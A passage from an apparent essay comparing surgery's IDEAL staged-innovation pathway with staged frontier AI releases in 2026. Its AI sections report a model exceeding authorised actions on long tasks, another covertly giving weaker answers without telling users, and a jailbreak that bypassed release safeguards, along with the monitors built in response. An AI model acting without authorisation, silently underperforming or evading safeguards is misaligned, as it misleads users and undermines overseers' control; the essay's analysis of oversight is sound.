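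The Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer trial, or LACC, began in June 2008, before IDEAL was published. Its organisers expected to confirm that keyhole surgery was acceptable, and they designed it as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the old one. Over nine years, 33 centres around the world randomly assigned 319 women to keyhole surgery and 312 to open surgery, according to The ASCO Post's *Phase III Trial of Minimally Invasive vs Open Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy*. According to NEJM Clinician, the centres were proficient in keyhole surgery, and about 84% of the keyhole patients had the ordinary version and 16% the robotic one.

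The organisers stopped the trial early because too many women in the keyhole group were relapsing or dying. *Novel Treatment Concepts for Cervical Cancer* gives the figures published in 2018. After four and a half years, 86.0% of the keyhole group were alive without a recurrence, against 96.5% of the open group. At three years, 93.8% of the keyhole group were alive, against 99.0% of the open group. The estimated death rate was six times as high with keyhole surgery, but there were so few deaths that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20.

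Longer follow-up narrowed the gap in death rates but did not close it. Houston Methodist's *Pivotal cervical cancer study finds open surgery superior to minimally invasive techniques* reports the final analysis, in which 90.6% of the keyhole group and 96.2% of the open group were alive after four and a half years, or roughly one additional death for every 18 women who had keyhole surgery. The death rate was about three times as high with keyhole surgery, and the relapse rate about four times as high. The trial also found no significant difference in complications or quality of life, which surgeons had adopted keyhole surgery to improve.

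A second study came out on the same day as the first LACC results. MD Anderson Cancer Center, whose researchers had led both, announced them together in *Minimally invasive surgery associated with worse survival for women with cervical cancer* (2018). *Radical Hysterectomy for Early Stage Cervical Cancer* summarises the second, by Melamed and colleagues, which covered 2,461 American women treated from 2010 to 2013. Within four years, 9.1% of those who had keyhole surgery had died, against 5.3% of those who had open surgery. These figures are adjusted for the keyhole patients' tendency to have smaller and less aggressive tumours. Earlier comparisons may have missed the harm because patients with such tumours would be expected to do better anyway.

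Melamed and colleagues also examined a national cancer database for 2000 to 2010 and found that survival fell by 0.8% a year as keyhole surgery spread. The study appeared eight years after these data ended. Someone monitoring survival might have raised the alarm much sooner, although the trend could not have proved that the operation caused the decline.

Surgeons responded quickly to LACC. In the United States, the share of radical hysterectomies done by keyhole surgery fell from about 75% in 2017 to about 11% in 2022. *Learning Laparoscopic Radical Hysterectomy* cites a study of 2,437 patients that found keyhole surgery had fallen substantially in both academic and non-academic hospitals. European cancer specialists amended their guidelines to remove the preference for keyhole surgery, according to *Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer*.

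Some surgeons still dispute how far the result applies, citing a study in which a single experienced team did as well with keyhole surgery as with open surgery. That study lacked LACC's random assignment across many hospitals, but it leaves open the possibility that some surgeons or patients would do well with keyhole surgery. *ROCC/GOG-3043* describes a further randomised trial, which compares robotic with open surgery and measures survival without recurrence at three years.

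The early IDEAL stages would probably not have caught this problem. Stages 1 to 2b focus on safety and short-term results, and a surgeon who saw patients going home sooner had no reason to suspect that more of them would relapse years later. Only a randomised trial or careful long-term monitoring could show that. But requiring a trial before widespread use could have made surgeons wait a long time, since LACC enrolled about two women per centre per year. Recruitment would probably have been faster if the keyhole operation had been available only within the trial.

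McCulloch and colleagues credit the American Society of Colon and Rectal Surgeons with effectively controlling the use of keyhole surgery for colon cancer for more than five years while researchers ran a large randomised trial. The society had no legal power to do this, but its members evidently complied.

Trials that find no benefit seem to affect adoption less than trials that find harm. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Health technology assessment of surgical robots*, note that the ROLARR trial found no significant advantage for robots over ordinary keyhole surgery, yet hospitals have continued to adopt them. Surgeons find robots more comfortable to use. A robot can cost more than $2 million, before maintenance and disposable instruments, so a hospital that has bought one has a reason to keep using it. In 2024 the IDEAL Collaboration published separate guidance on evaluating surgical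 robots, which includes monitoring them after adoption.

### An outside gate: NICE in Britain

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) also advises British hospitals on individual procedures. It started its interventional procedures programme after a public inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol. Anyone can notify NICE of a procedure, but clinicians submit most notifications. To qualify, a procedure must already be in use or be about to be used outside research for the first time, according to NICE's *Interventional procedures programme manual* (2016, last updated November 2025). Small variations, such as a slightly longer cut, do not qualify. A committee then reviews the published evidence on safety and efficacy, takes advice from specialists and patients, and consults the public on a draft. The committee does not consider cost.

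NICE's *Draft recommendations* sets out four possible results. In *Decision-making by the NICE Interventional Procedures Advisory Committee* (2019), Carroll, Dickson and colleagues counted how often the committee reached each one in 496 recommendations from 2003 to 2018.

| Recommendation (former name) | Usual reason | What hospitals and clinicians should do | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
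| Can be used (standard arrangements) | Enough good, consistent evidence; harms normally no worse than those of comparable procedures | Offer it with the usual consent, audit and oversight | 50% |
| Can be used with evidence generation (special arrangements) | Significant uncertainty about safety or efficacy | Inform the hospital's head of clinical governance, tell patients about the uncertainty, and collect data through audit or research | 37% |
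| More research is needed (research only) | Still experimental, or uncertainty too great for ordinary use | Offer it only in research that an ethics committee has approved | 11% |
| Should not be used (do not use) | No efficacy, or unacceptable risk | Do not offer it | 2% |

The second category is the most interesting as a model because it offers an option between approval and prohibition. Patients can have the procedure while the evidence for it is still limited, but they have to know this, and their results have to be added to the evidence. NICE reconsiders these procedures every few years and can move them to another category.

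NICE has become stricter. Carroll and colleagues found that the share of standard recommendations fell over the period, while research-only recommendations became more common. Excluding a few outliers, the evidence covered an average of 4,867 patients for standard recommendations, 709 for special arrangements and 386 for research only. A randomised trial or systematic review supported every standard recommendation they examined from 2017 and 2018.

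But the committee has no fixed threshold for evidence. It gave one procedure a standard recommendation for patients who were unsuitable for other surgery, on evidence from only 226 patients, because they had few or no alternatives. The same guidance put the procedure under special arrangements for patients who could have a different operation. How much evidence NICE expects therefore depends partly on what happens to patients who don't get the new treatment. This is sensible, and a single numerical standard would not allow for it.

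The programme also covers the period before NICE makes a decision. NICE's *Interventional procedures guidance* tells a clinician who wants to introduce a procedure to notify the hospital's new procedures committee. If NICE has already published guidance on the procedure, the clinician must follow it, with suitable training, written information for patients and arrangements for collecting data. If not, the clinician should notify NICE and meanwhile use the procedure only in research, or exceptionally for individually named patients. The programme manual is more lenient and calls only for additional arrangements for consent, oversight, audit and research while NICE prepares its guidance.

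NICE's guidance is not legally binding, and it does not say how many procedures a surgeon should have done before working alone. NICE leaves such standards to the bodies that pay for care. These bodies have some leverage, because a hospital that ignores NICE may not be paid for the procedure. Mid and South Essex ICB, which buys health care for part of eastern England, states in its policy that NICE's procedure guidance does not oblige it to pay for a procedure, so it decides for itself.

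### How closely researchers follow IDEAL

IDEAL has no equivalent of NICE's committee, so the best evidence of whether researchers follow it comes from their own papers. Many papers cite it without saying much about it. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* (Olivier, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) searched for recent papers citing IDEAL and found 1,071 records, of which only 157 mentioned it in the title or abstract. After unsuitable papers were excluded and older ones from a previous review were added, the review had 104 studies, published between 2011 and 2023.

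Of these studies, 76 reported a total of 425 modifications. Two thirds were changes to the procedure, such as a different step or a new position for the patient. The rest were changes to a device or to the choice of patients. The total includes 56 cases in which surgeons switched to another procedure or gave up. Surgeons would previously have left much of this out of their papers, so IDEAL may well have encouraged more open reporting. However, the review had no comparison group of studies that did not follow IDEAL.

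Reporting also has large gaps. About a third of stage 2a studies mentioned no changes, although reporting changes is the central requirement at that stage. It seems unlikely that so many operations still in development went unchanged, though some may have. In stage 2b, only 4 of 12 studies reported any changes. More than 40% of all the studies did not report how many surgeons took part, which makes it impossible to judge a learning curve. Some studies mentioned refining the technique without explaining how, so other surgeons could not learn from the refinement.

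Researchers also put their studies in the wrong stage. One study labelled stage 1 had 37 patients, although that stage is meant for fewer than ten. Another labelled a laboratory simulation stage 1, its first three patients stage 2a and the next 15 stage 2b, but under IDEAL's definitions these were the preclinical stage, stage 1 and stage 2a. The second study's labels make the operation sound more mature than it is, because readers expect a stage 2b study to involve several hospitals and perhaps 100 patients.

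Ota, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*, found the same kind of error in brain and spine surgery. Researchers tried to match their work to a stage in only 6 of the 14 original studies examined, and one of those six was an animal study assigned to stages 1 and 2a. Ota and colleagues suspect that many surgeons have not heard of IDEAL. They also blame surgeons' preference for reviewing their own past cases, which is cheap and needs only one hospital.

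*Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* (Richards, Cousins and colleagues, 2024) analysed 48 papers published up to 2020 to see how their authors chose a stage. Most authors explained their choice by citing a lack of earlier studies or unanswered questions about safety and feasibility, as IDEAL recommends. But they used words such as "innovation" and "modification" without defining them, and some described the same procedure as new, modified and established.

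IDEAL calls for research ethics approval in most of its stages. Yet 12 of the 48 papers reported no approval of any kind, and another five reported that approval was not obtained or not needed. Thirteen more reported only local approval, and it is unclear what those local committees had checked. Some of the 12 may have had approval but not mentioned it. But these researchers had chosen to follow IDEAL and said so prominently, so practice among other surgeons is probably worse.

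Perhaps the most important finding is that, of the nine papers that followed a procedure through more than one stage, only one gave emerging safety results as its reason for advancing. The other teams may have had good reasons they did not report. But if researchers don't say what result would justify the next stage, the stages become labels for work they would have done anyway. In three papers the surgeons abandoned the procedure, in one case because of a "loss of confidence", so a few teams did stop when things went badly and published the fact.

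Part of the trouble is that surgeons find it hard to tell which stage they are in. *Practical guide to the Idea, Development and Exploration stages* (2016) offers a decision aid for identifying the stage from published reports, but surgeons publish only some of what they do. A technique can also be stable in one hospital while surgeons in another are still changing it. Richards and colleagues suggest that researchers classify an operation by how much they know about its risks, with less concern for how new it is. This would be better, because a small change can be dangerous and an entirely new procedure can be fairly safe.

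These reviews do not measure how much sound research surgeons do overall. Ota and colleagues cite a count of 401 randomised trials in neurosurgery between 2003 and 2016, and such trials can meet stage 3's requirements without mentioning IDEAL.

### Whether it protects patients, and why it is voluntary

No study appears to have shown that patients come to less harm when surgeons follow IDEAL. In 2019 Hirst and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had little experience of using it in a planned way and that its effects still needed empirical study. They did not know whether a stage 2b study achieves its main purpose of making a successful randomised trial more likely. The later reviews examined what researchers wrote in their papers and did not compare patients' outcomes.

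Comparing the safety of operations introduced with and without IDEAL would be difficult. Surgeons who follow IDEAL voluntarily are probably more careful than average, so their patients might do better for reasons unrelated to the stages. Each new operation also has its own risks, and a very safe one would cause few complications under any system. Researchers could introduce the pathway in hospitals in a random order and compare serious complications from new procedures, but they would need a great many hospitals because each introduces few new operations.

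The case for IDEAL therefore rests on the support for its separate parts. LACC shows that a randomised comparison is valuable even when it comes late. The small Japanese study of gallbladder surgeons suggests that supervision during the learning curve prevents complications. There is a strong argument for complete reporting of early cases, but little direct evidence. Nobody has shown that doing all of these things in IDEAL's order works better than doing only the most useful ones.

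IDEAL's designers deliberately kept it undemanding. McCulloch and colleagues feared that unrealistic standards would hinder useful innovation, and that surgeons would not adopt rules that got in the way of their work. They wanted ethics committees to respond quickly to early studies and to start by presuming in favour of innovation. They also thought regulators should leave inventors room to protect their intellectual property, though patients' safety had to come before profit.

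A surgeon whose new operation has killed a patient has strong reasons to keep quiet, and a harsh system would strengthen them. The 2009 paper therefore proposed a register of first operations where surgeons could report bad outcomes anonymously, as pilots can report mistakes through a confidential scheme. The 2019 update suggested legal protection like that given to transport accident investigations, but it also considered making reports a professional or legal obligation. If reporting is voluntary, the worst results are the most likely to go unreported, but requiring reports without protecting surgeons encourages them to hide those results.

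Instead of direct regulation, McCulloch and colleagues proposed working through institutions that surgeons already depend on. Journals could refuse poorly reported studies, specialist societies could make the use of registers a condition of recognition, and insurers or health services could pay for a new procedure only if surgeons collected data on it. They did want tougher regulation of devices, and gave the example of radiofrequency ablation, in which doctors destroy tissue with heat from an electrical probe. Manufacturers had to show that their probes destroyed tissue without hurting patients, but not that this helped people with liver cancer. McCulloch and colleagues believed that if regulators had required proof of this benefit, the industry would already have paid for a randomised trial.

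The reviews suggest that voluntary adoption has produced only partial compliance, even among researchers who say they follow IDEAL. Stricter rules would presumably improve compliance but add some delay and paperwork. McCulloch and colleagues fear that such rules would stifle innovation, but they do not estimate how many worthwhile operations the rules would prevent. The evidence for this harm is therefore about as limited as the evidence for the pathway's effect on patients.

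## How are frontier models released in stages today?

AI companies staged some of their releases long before any government asked them to. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It let a few news outlets try a demonstration, later published a partial version, and released the whole model months after that. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In 2025 OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the company had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it at the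 time. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI was too cautious, because a careful first stage will always look unnecessary once a product has proved safe.

### Claude Mythos Preview: from staff to about 200 organisations

While Anthropic was still training Claude Mythos Preview, its staff saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. They were worried enough to do something new. Before most of the company could use the model, they spent 24 hours reviewing whether it might damage Anthropic's own computer systems. It passed, and an early version went into use among staff on 24 February 2026. This history comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.)

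The review lasted only one day and evidently did not find everything. Anthropic reports that early internal versions of Mythos Preview took a few problematic actions, and that Anthropic found some problems in its own safety processes after staff had used the model. Testing also showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it.

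Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the limited release that the company announced on 7 April. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to secure their software, as would more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important programs. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Many partners had already had the model for several weeks before the announcement, so outsiders must have received it soon after Anthropic's own staff did.

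Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders a head start. It expected that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and that some might release them without safeguards. Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials, but it seems to have decided on the restriction itself.

A footnote in the system card adds that the restriction was not required by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Under those rules, Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The company's leaders therefore chose the most cautious release of the year without any progression criterion requiring it. Leaders under more commercial pressure could have followed the same policy and put the model on sale.

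On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. That figure counts flaws found, not flaws fixed, and Anthropic identified checking and repairing them as the new bottleneck.

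In the same announcement, Anthropic said that general access would require highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, it released a model of this class to the public.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: public for three days

That release, on 9 June, consisted of two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that it was the first model of its class that ordinary customers could use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The main difference was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for dangerous content. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that when a classifier flags a request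 to Fable 5, such as one about hacking, biology or chemistry, the model either refuses it or passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them, and none found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. This is evidence that the safeguards are robust, but the announcement of 2 June did not specify how robust they had to be, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic met its own standard or relaxed it.

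The limited release also could not have shown whether Fable 5 was safe for the public. Glasswing's partners had shown what defenders could do with a powerful model under contract, but its safety in public use depended on whether Fable 5's classifiers would hold up against people trying to misuse it. Anthropic did have a sensible plan to try new safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk.

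General users quickly objected to how Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to handle questions about building advanced AI. The model gave deliberately weaker answers, which the system card disclosed, but users saw no notice when they asked. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic soon changed the model so that it refuses such requests openly or notifies users that a weaker model is answering. Surgeons make this kind of change in IDEAL's stage 2a, when only a few tens of patients are involved. A short trial with a few hundred AI developers would probably have drawn the same complaint.

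On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights.

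The letter cited national security without giving details. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The reported reason was a paper by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reports that this raised fears in the White House about China getting access to Mythos 5. Anthropic says the researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5. The two accounts may be compatible, since Fable 5 without its safeguards would be much the same as Mythos 5.

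Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak mattered. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including some of its own weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that no developer could release a frontier model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it.

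Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others shared it. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both the original and the revised safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the department had to act within days, unless it had evidence it did not share.

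The less restricted model, Mythos 5, came back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic return it to a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, who are easier to supervise than the general public because they are few and known. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before.

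Nobody had announced in advance what would cause or end a withdrawal, so in that respect the episode resembled the heart transplant moratorium more than a stopping rule. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily someone could find it. With such a scale, a government could at least announce beforehand which score would justify a recall.

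The two versions remain separate. In October Anthropic opened a larger programme for security professionals. The programme has three levels of access and includes a successor called Mythos 5.1. Anthropic never planned a general release of Mythos Preview. It does not seem to intend the least restricted version of its strongest model to reach everyone, whereas a successful operation is eventually offered to every suitable patient.

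### The executive order and GPT-5.6 Sol

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed a much milder policy. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. He reportedly did so after the investor David Sacks raised concerns. Trump had worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

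In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House asks officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the first outside users.

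The order's 30-day period comes before release to "other trusted partners", one stage earlier than the public release described in news reports. A model could therefore go from staff to government testers, then to selected partners, then to the public. The order names no test result that would delay any of these steps, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement. Officials can examine the model but gain no new power to refuse it. The export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic are a separate, compulsory power.

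Officials had 60 days to design the framework and had not finished when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June the company gave about 20 customers access to Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked for this limit and that OpenAI had shared the customers' names with officials. O'Brien and The Next Web (2026) report that the administration also approved the customers. The Next Web calls this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

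OpenAI complied but objected to the practice as a "long-term default". It argued that such limits keep the best tools from ordinary users and businesses, and from cyber defenders and foreign partners who need them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were choosing who got access without any law or process. Her objection seems stronger, at least in this case. OpenAI started opening Sol to the general public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, with the administration's approval, as Quartz (2026) reports. A government that can choose a company's customers without published criteria could favour some firms for reasons unrelated to safety, which is a bigger problem than a two-week delay.

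OpenAI also had its own reasons for a phased release. Sol had not crossed the company's highest threshold for cyber risk, because in tests on two web browsers it found flaws but did not build a complete working attack by itself. However, the company conceded that such tests cannot cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

The preview partly tested whether the safeguards would interfere with legitimate work. Twenty trusted customers can provide useful evidence on this, but much less on whether the safeguards stop attackers, because OpenAI and the government had picked customers who were unlikely to attack anyone. Surgeons have a similar difficulty when they try a new operation on their healthiest patients. For evidence about attackers, OpenAI relied on hired experts and on automated attacks that used more than 700,000 hours of processor time.

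### Gemini 4 Carbon

By October, this kind of limited first release had begun to look routine. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, two weeks after releasing its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, to everyone. It presented Carbon as its strongest model, built for long programming tasks and for finding and fixing security flaws. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that only vetted defenders could use it at first. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (TrustList, 2026) adds that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing.

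According to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a German news report, Google released Carbon first to a selection of cyber defenders and then gradually widened access. The defenders came through the Fairwind Program, which had more than 650 partners, according to the same report. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) had introduced Fairwind in September as a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners. Applicants undergo a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the tools, and they must log that use and may not share their access.

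These conditions are sensible, but they apply to users rather than to the model. Google promised developers, businesses and consumers access "as soon as possible" but gave no date. It opened Carbon to all three groups on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The restricted period had lasted 13 days, as long as Sol's.

Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, reports that consumers needed a subscription to use the model, starting at $100 a month in the United States, and that developers also had to pay. Charging for access limits the number of users, but it is a poor safety filter because criminals can pay too.

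### A pause inside OpenAI

Outsiders seldom learn what goes wrong while only a company's staff are using a model. OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of one such case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. The case involved a general-purpose model that can work on its own for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry.

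OpenAI had given a limited number of staff access and monitored what the model did. Sometimes the model pursued its task by doing things that its users had not authorised. The company's earlier tests had not revealed this, since it had designed them for models that work for shorter periods. It paused access and made several changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
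- It built a monitor that follows a whole session, where earlier controls had judged single actions, and that can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

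This case comes closest of any in 2026 to following IDEAL's recommendations for surgeons. OpenAI started with few users, stopped when something went wrong, changed the model and its safeguards, explained the changes, and told other developers about failures it could have kept private. OpenAI concluded, much as IDEAL's designers did, that testing beforehand cannot replace careful observation of early use.

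The evidence that the changes worked is weaker. The replay mostly tested the safeguards against failures OpenAI already knew about, whereas a surgeon who changes a stitch after several leaks needs to see it hold in new patients. The weeks of renewed use provide better evidence, but OpenAI did not publish how many staff used the model, how many tasks it attempted or how often it failed before and after the pause. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether "no serious circumvention" covers fifty tasks or ten thousand. OpenAI also decided by itself when to resume, and did not publish a criterion the model had to meet.

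### The 2026 releases beside IDEAL's stages

None of these companies claimed to be following surgery's pathway, so the matches in this table are approximate.

| IDEAL stage | Nearest step in 2026 | Who decided to go on | Main difference from surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Safety tests; Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview; attempts to defeat Fable 5's safeguards | The developer | Testing continues alongside real use |
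| 1. Idea | First staff use, from 24 February for Mythos Preview | The developer | Widespread use among staff, where a surgeon would start with fewer than ten patients |
| 2a. Development | OpenAI's pause, changes and restored access for its long-running model | OpenAI | Published changes, but no complete series of cases |
| 2b. Exploration | Mythos Preview at about 50 and then about 200 organisations; Sol at about 20; Carbon with selected defenders | Anthropic for Mythos Preview; OpenAI with the administration's approval for Sol; Google for Carbon | Aimed at defence or at testing safeguards, with no trial to follow |
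| 3. Assessment | None | Nobody | No controlled comparison before wide use |
| 4. Long-term study | Monitoring of public use; Fable 5's withdrawal and new classifier | The developer, and the Commerce Department for Fable 5 | Each company monitors its own users, with no shared registry |

Stage 3 is the largest gap. Before Fable 5, Sol and Carbon reached the public, no one appears to have compared outcomes for people or organisations that had the model with outcomes for similar ones that did not. Developers compare their models with older ones on benchmarks, but these measure performance on set tasks, not the results of using a model. The nearest thing to a stage 3 study is the "uplift trial", which measures how much a model helps people with a particular task. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview included one in virology. Such a trial can address one specific danger but cannot show whether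 wide access does more good than harm.

The lack of a comparison mattered in June, when the dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether it gave attackers anything they could not get from models already on sale. Anthropic compared Amazon's findings with what other models could do only after the government had become alarmed, and by then Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days.

Stage 2b also has only a partial counterpart, because none of these limited releases prepared for a trial. Project Glasswing could have included a randomised roll-out like the one McCulloch and colleagues suggested for surgery. About 150 organisations joined in June, two months after the first group. If Anthropic had chosen at random which qualified organisations went first, it could have compared how quickly the two groups repaired serious flaws. This comparison would have measured the benefit to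 defenders, though not the harm that attackers might do with a public model. Anthropic had a good reason not to choose at random, since a successful attack on some of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people, but it could have admitted the most critical ones first and randomised the rest.

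## What would learning-curve accounting mean for a model release?

Surgeons usually get better at a new operation as they repeat it. A learning curve plots an outcome, such as complications or operating time, against the number of operations the surgeon has done. Learning-curve accounting means recording results in the order the operations were done and allowing for experience when judging them. No company seems to have published the results of a frontier model's release this way, although Anthropic has studied how its users change with experience.

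### How surgeons measure a learning curve

Sweden's gallstone register covers more than 90% of gallbladder removals in the country, and a surgeon who joins it must state how many of these operations they have already done. *Learning curve and patient outcomes in gallstone surgery* (Young, Enochsson and colleagues, 2026) used the register to follow 1,664 surgeons through 139,010 operations. The average operation took 111 minutes at first and 75 minutes once a surgeon had done 800, with most of the improvement coming in the first 200.

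Complications matter more to patients than speed, and they follow a different learning curve. In a surgeon's first 50 operations, 7.0% of patients had complications if the surgeon worked alone and 4.7% if an assistant was present. The gap remained statistically significant until about 250 operations. For patients with an acutely inflamed gallbladder, surgeons needed about 600 operations to bring complications down to 3%. The end of learning in the same register therefore falls at 250, 600 or 800 operations, depending on the outcome measured and the patients included.

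The benefit of an assistant is uncertain. The register lists an assistant for only 4.3% of the operations and does not record what the assistant did. Young and colleagues also give complication rates for the first 199 operations of 2.5–3.5% without an assistant and 1–2% with one, which are hard to reconcile with the higher rates for the first 50. In both sets of figures, complication rates were lower with an assistant. Another problem is that surgeons who reached 800 operations may have been better from the start, since those with poor results had reason to stop.

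A single operation can have several learning curves. Wen, Liang and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the learning curve of laparoscopic choledochal cyst excision*, studied one surgeon's first 104 keyhole operations to remove bile duct cysts from children. They put the end of the curve at case 37 for the whole operation, case 29 for cutting out the cyst and case 42 for joining the bile duct to the bowel. Five of the first 37 children had complications, compared with one of the other 67. But the method finds the point at which a surgeon becomes faster than their own average, and any surgeon who speeds up will reach that point, even if they are not yet safe.

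The choice of outcome matters most when a serious complication is rare. Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, examined 637,765 gallbladder removals paid for by Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, including 15,145 done with a robot. Overall complication rates were almost identical, at 21.8% with the robot and 21.5% with ordinary keyhole surgery. Bile duct injuries, however, were more common with the robot, and a surgeon needed 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the keyhole rate. Of the 4,443 surgeons in the study, 87% did fewer than ten robotic operations, far short of that number, so the estimate must rest on a small minority of them.

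A fair curve also has to allow for differences between patients. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) used records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. Of the trainees' patients, 2.5% died, compared with 6.6% across the centre. But the trainees had easier patients, and when an operation went badly, a senior surgeon took over and the case was counted on the senior surgeon's record. The usual remedy is to estimate each patient's risk before the operation and compare the result with that estimate. In this series, the estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

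### A running total that signals trouble

A curve drawn years later is little use to the patients on it. The CUSUM chart lets surgeons check their results after every case. They first choose an acceptable failure rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁. Each case then gets a score, W:

- after a failure, W = ln(p₁ / p₀);
- after a success, W = ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)).

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The score measures how much better the unacceptable rate explains the result than the acceptable rate does. The running total after case t is

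Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

and the chart signals when X reaches a limit chosen in advance.

Suppose the acceptable rate is 2% and the unacceptable rate 4%. Each failure then adds 0.693 and each success subtracts 0.0206. With a limit of 2.77, a series might go like this:

| Case | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Ten successes | 0 |
| 11 | Failure | 0.693 |
| 20 | Failure, after eight successes | 1.221 |
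| 28 | Failure, after seven successes | 1.770 |
| 39 | Failure, after ten successes | 2.257 |
| 48 | Failure, after eight successes | 2.785, so the chart signals |

Five failures within any 38 cases, or four in a row, will cross this limit. The floor at zero stops a surgeon from building up credit. Without it, 200 successes would take the total down to about −4.1, and the next six failures would only bring it back to where it started.

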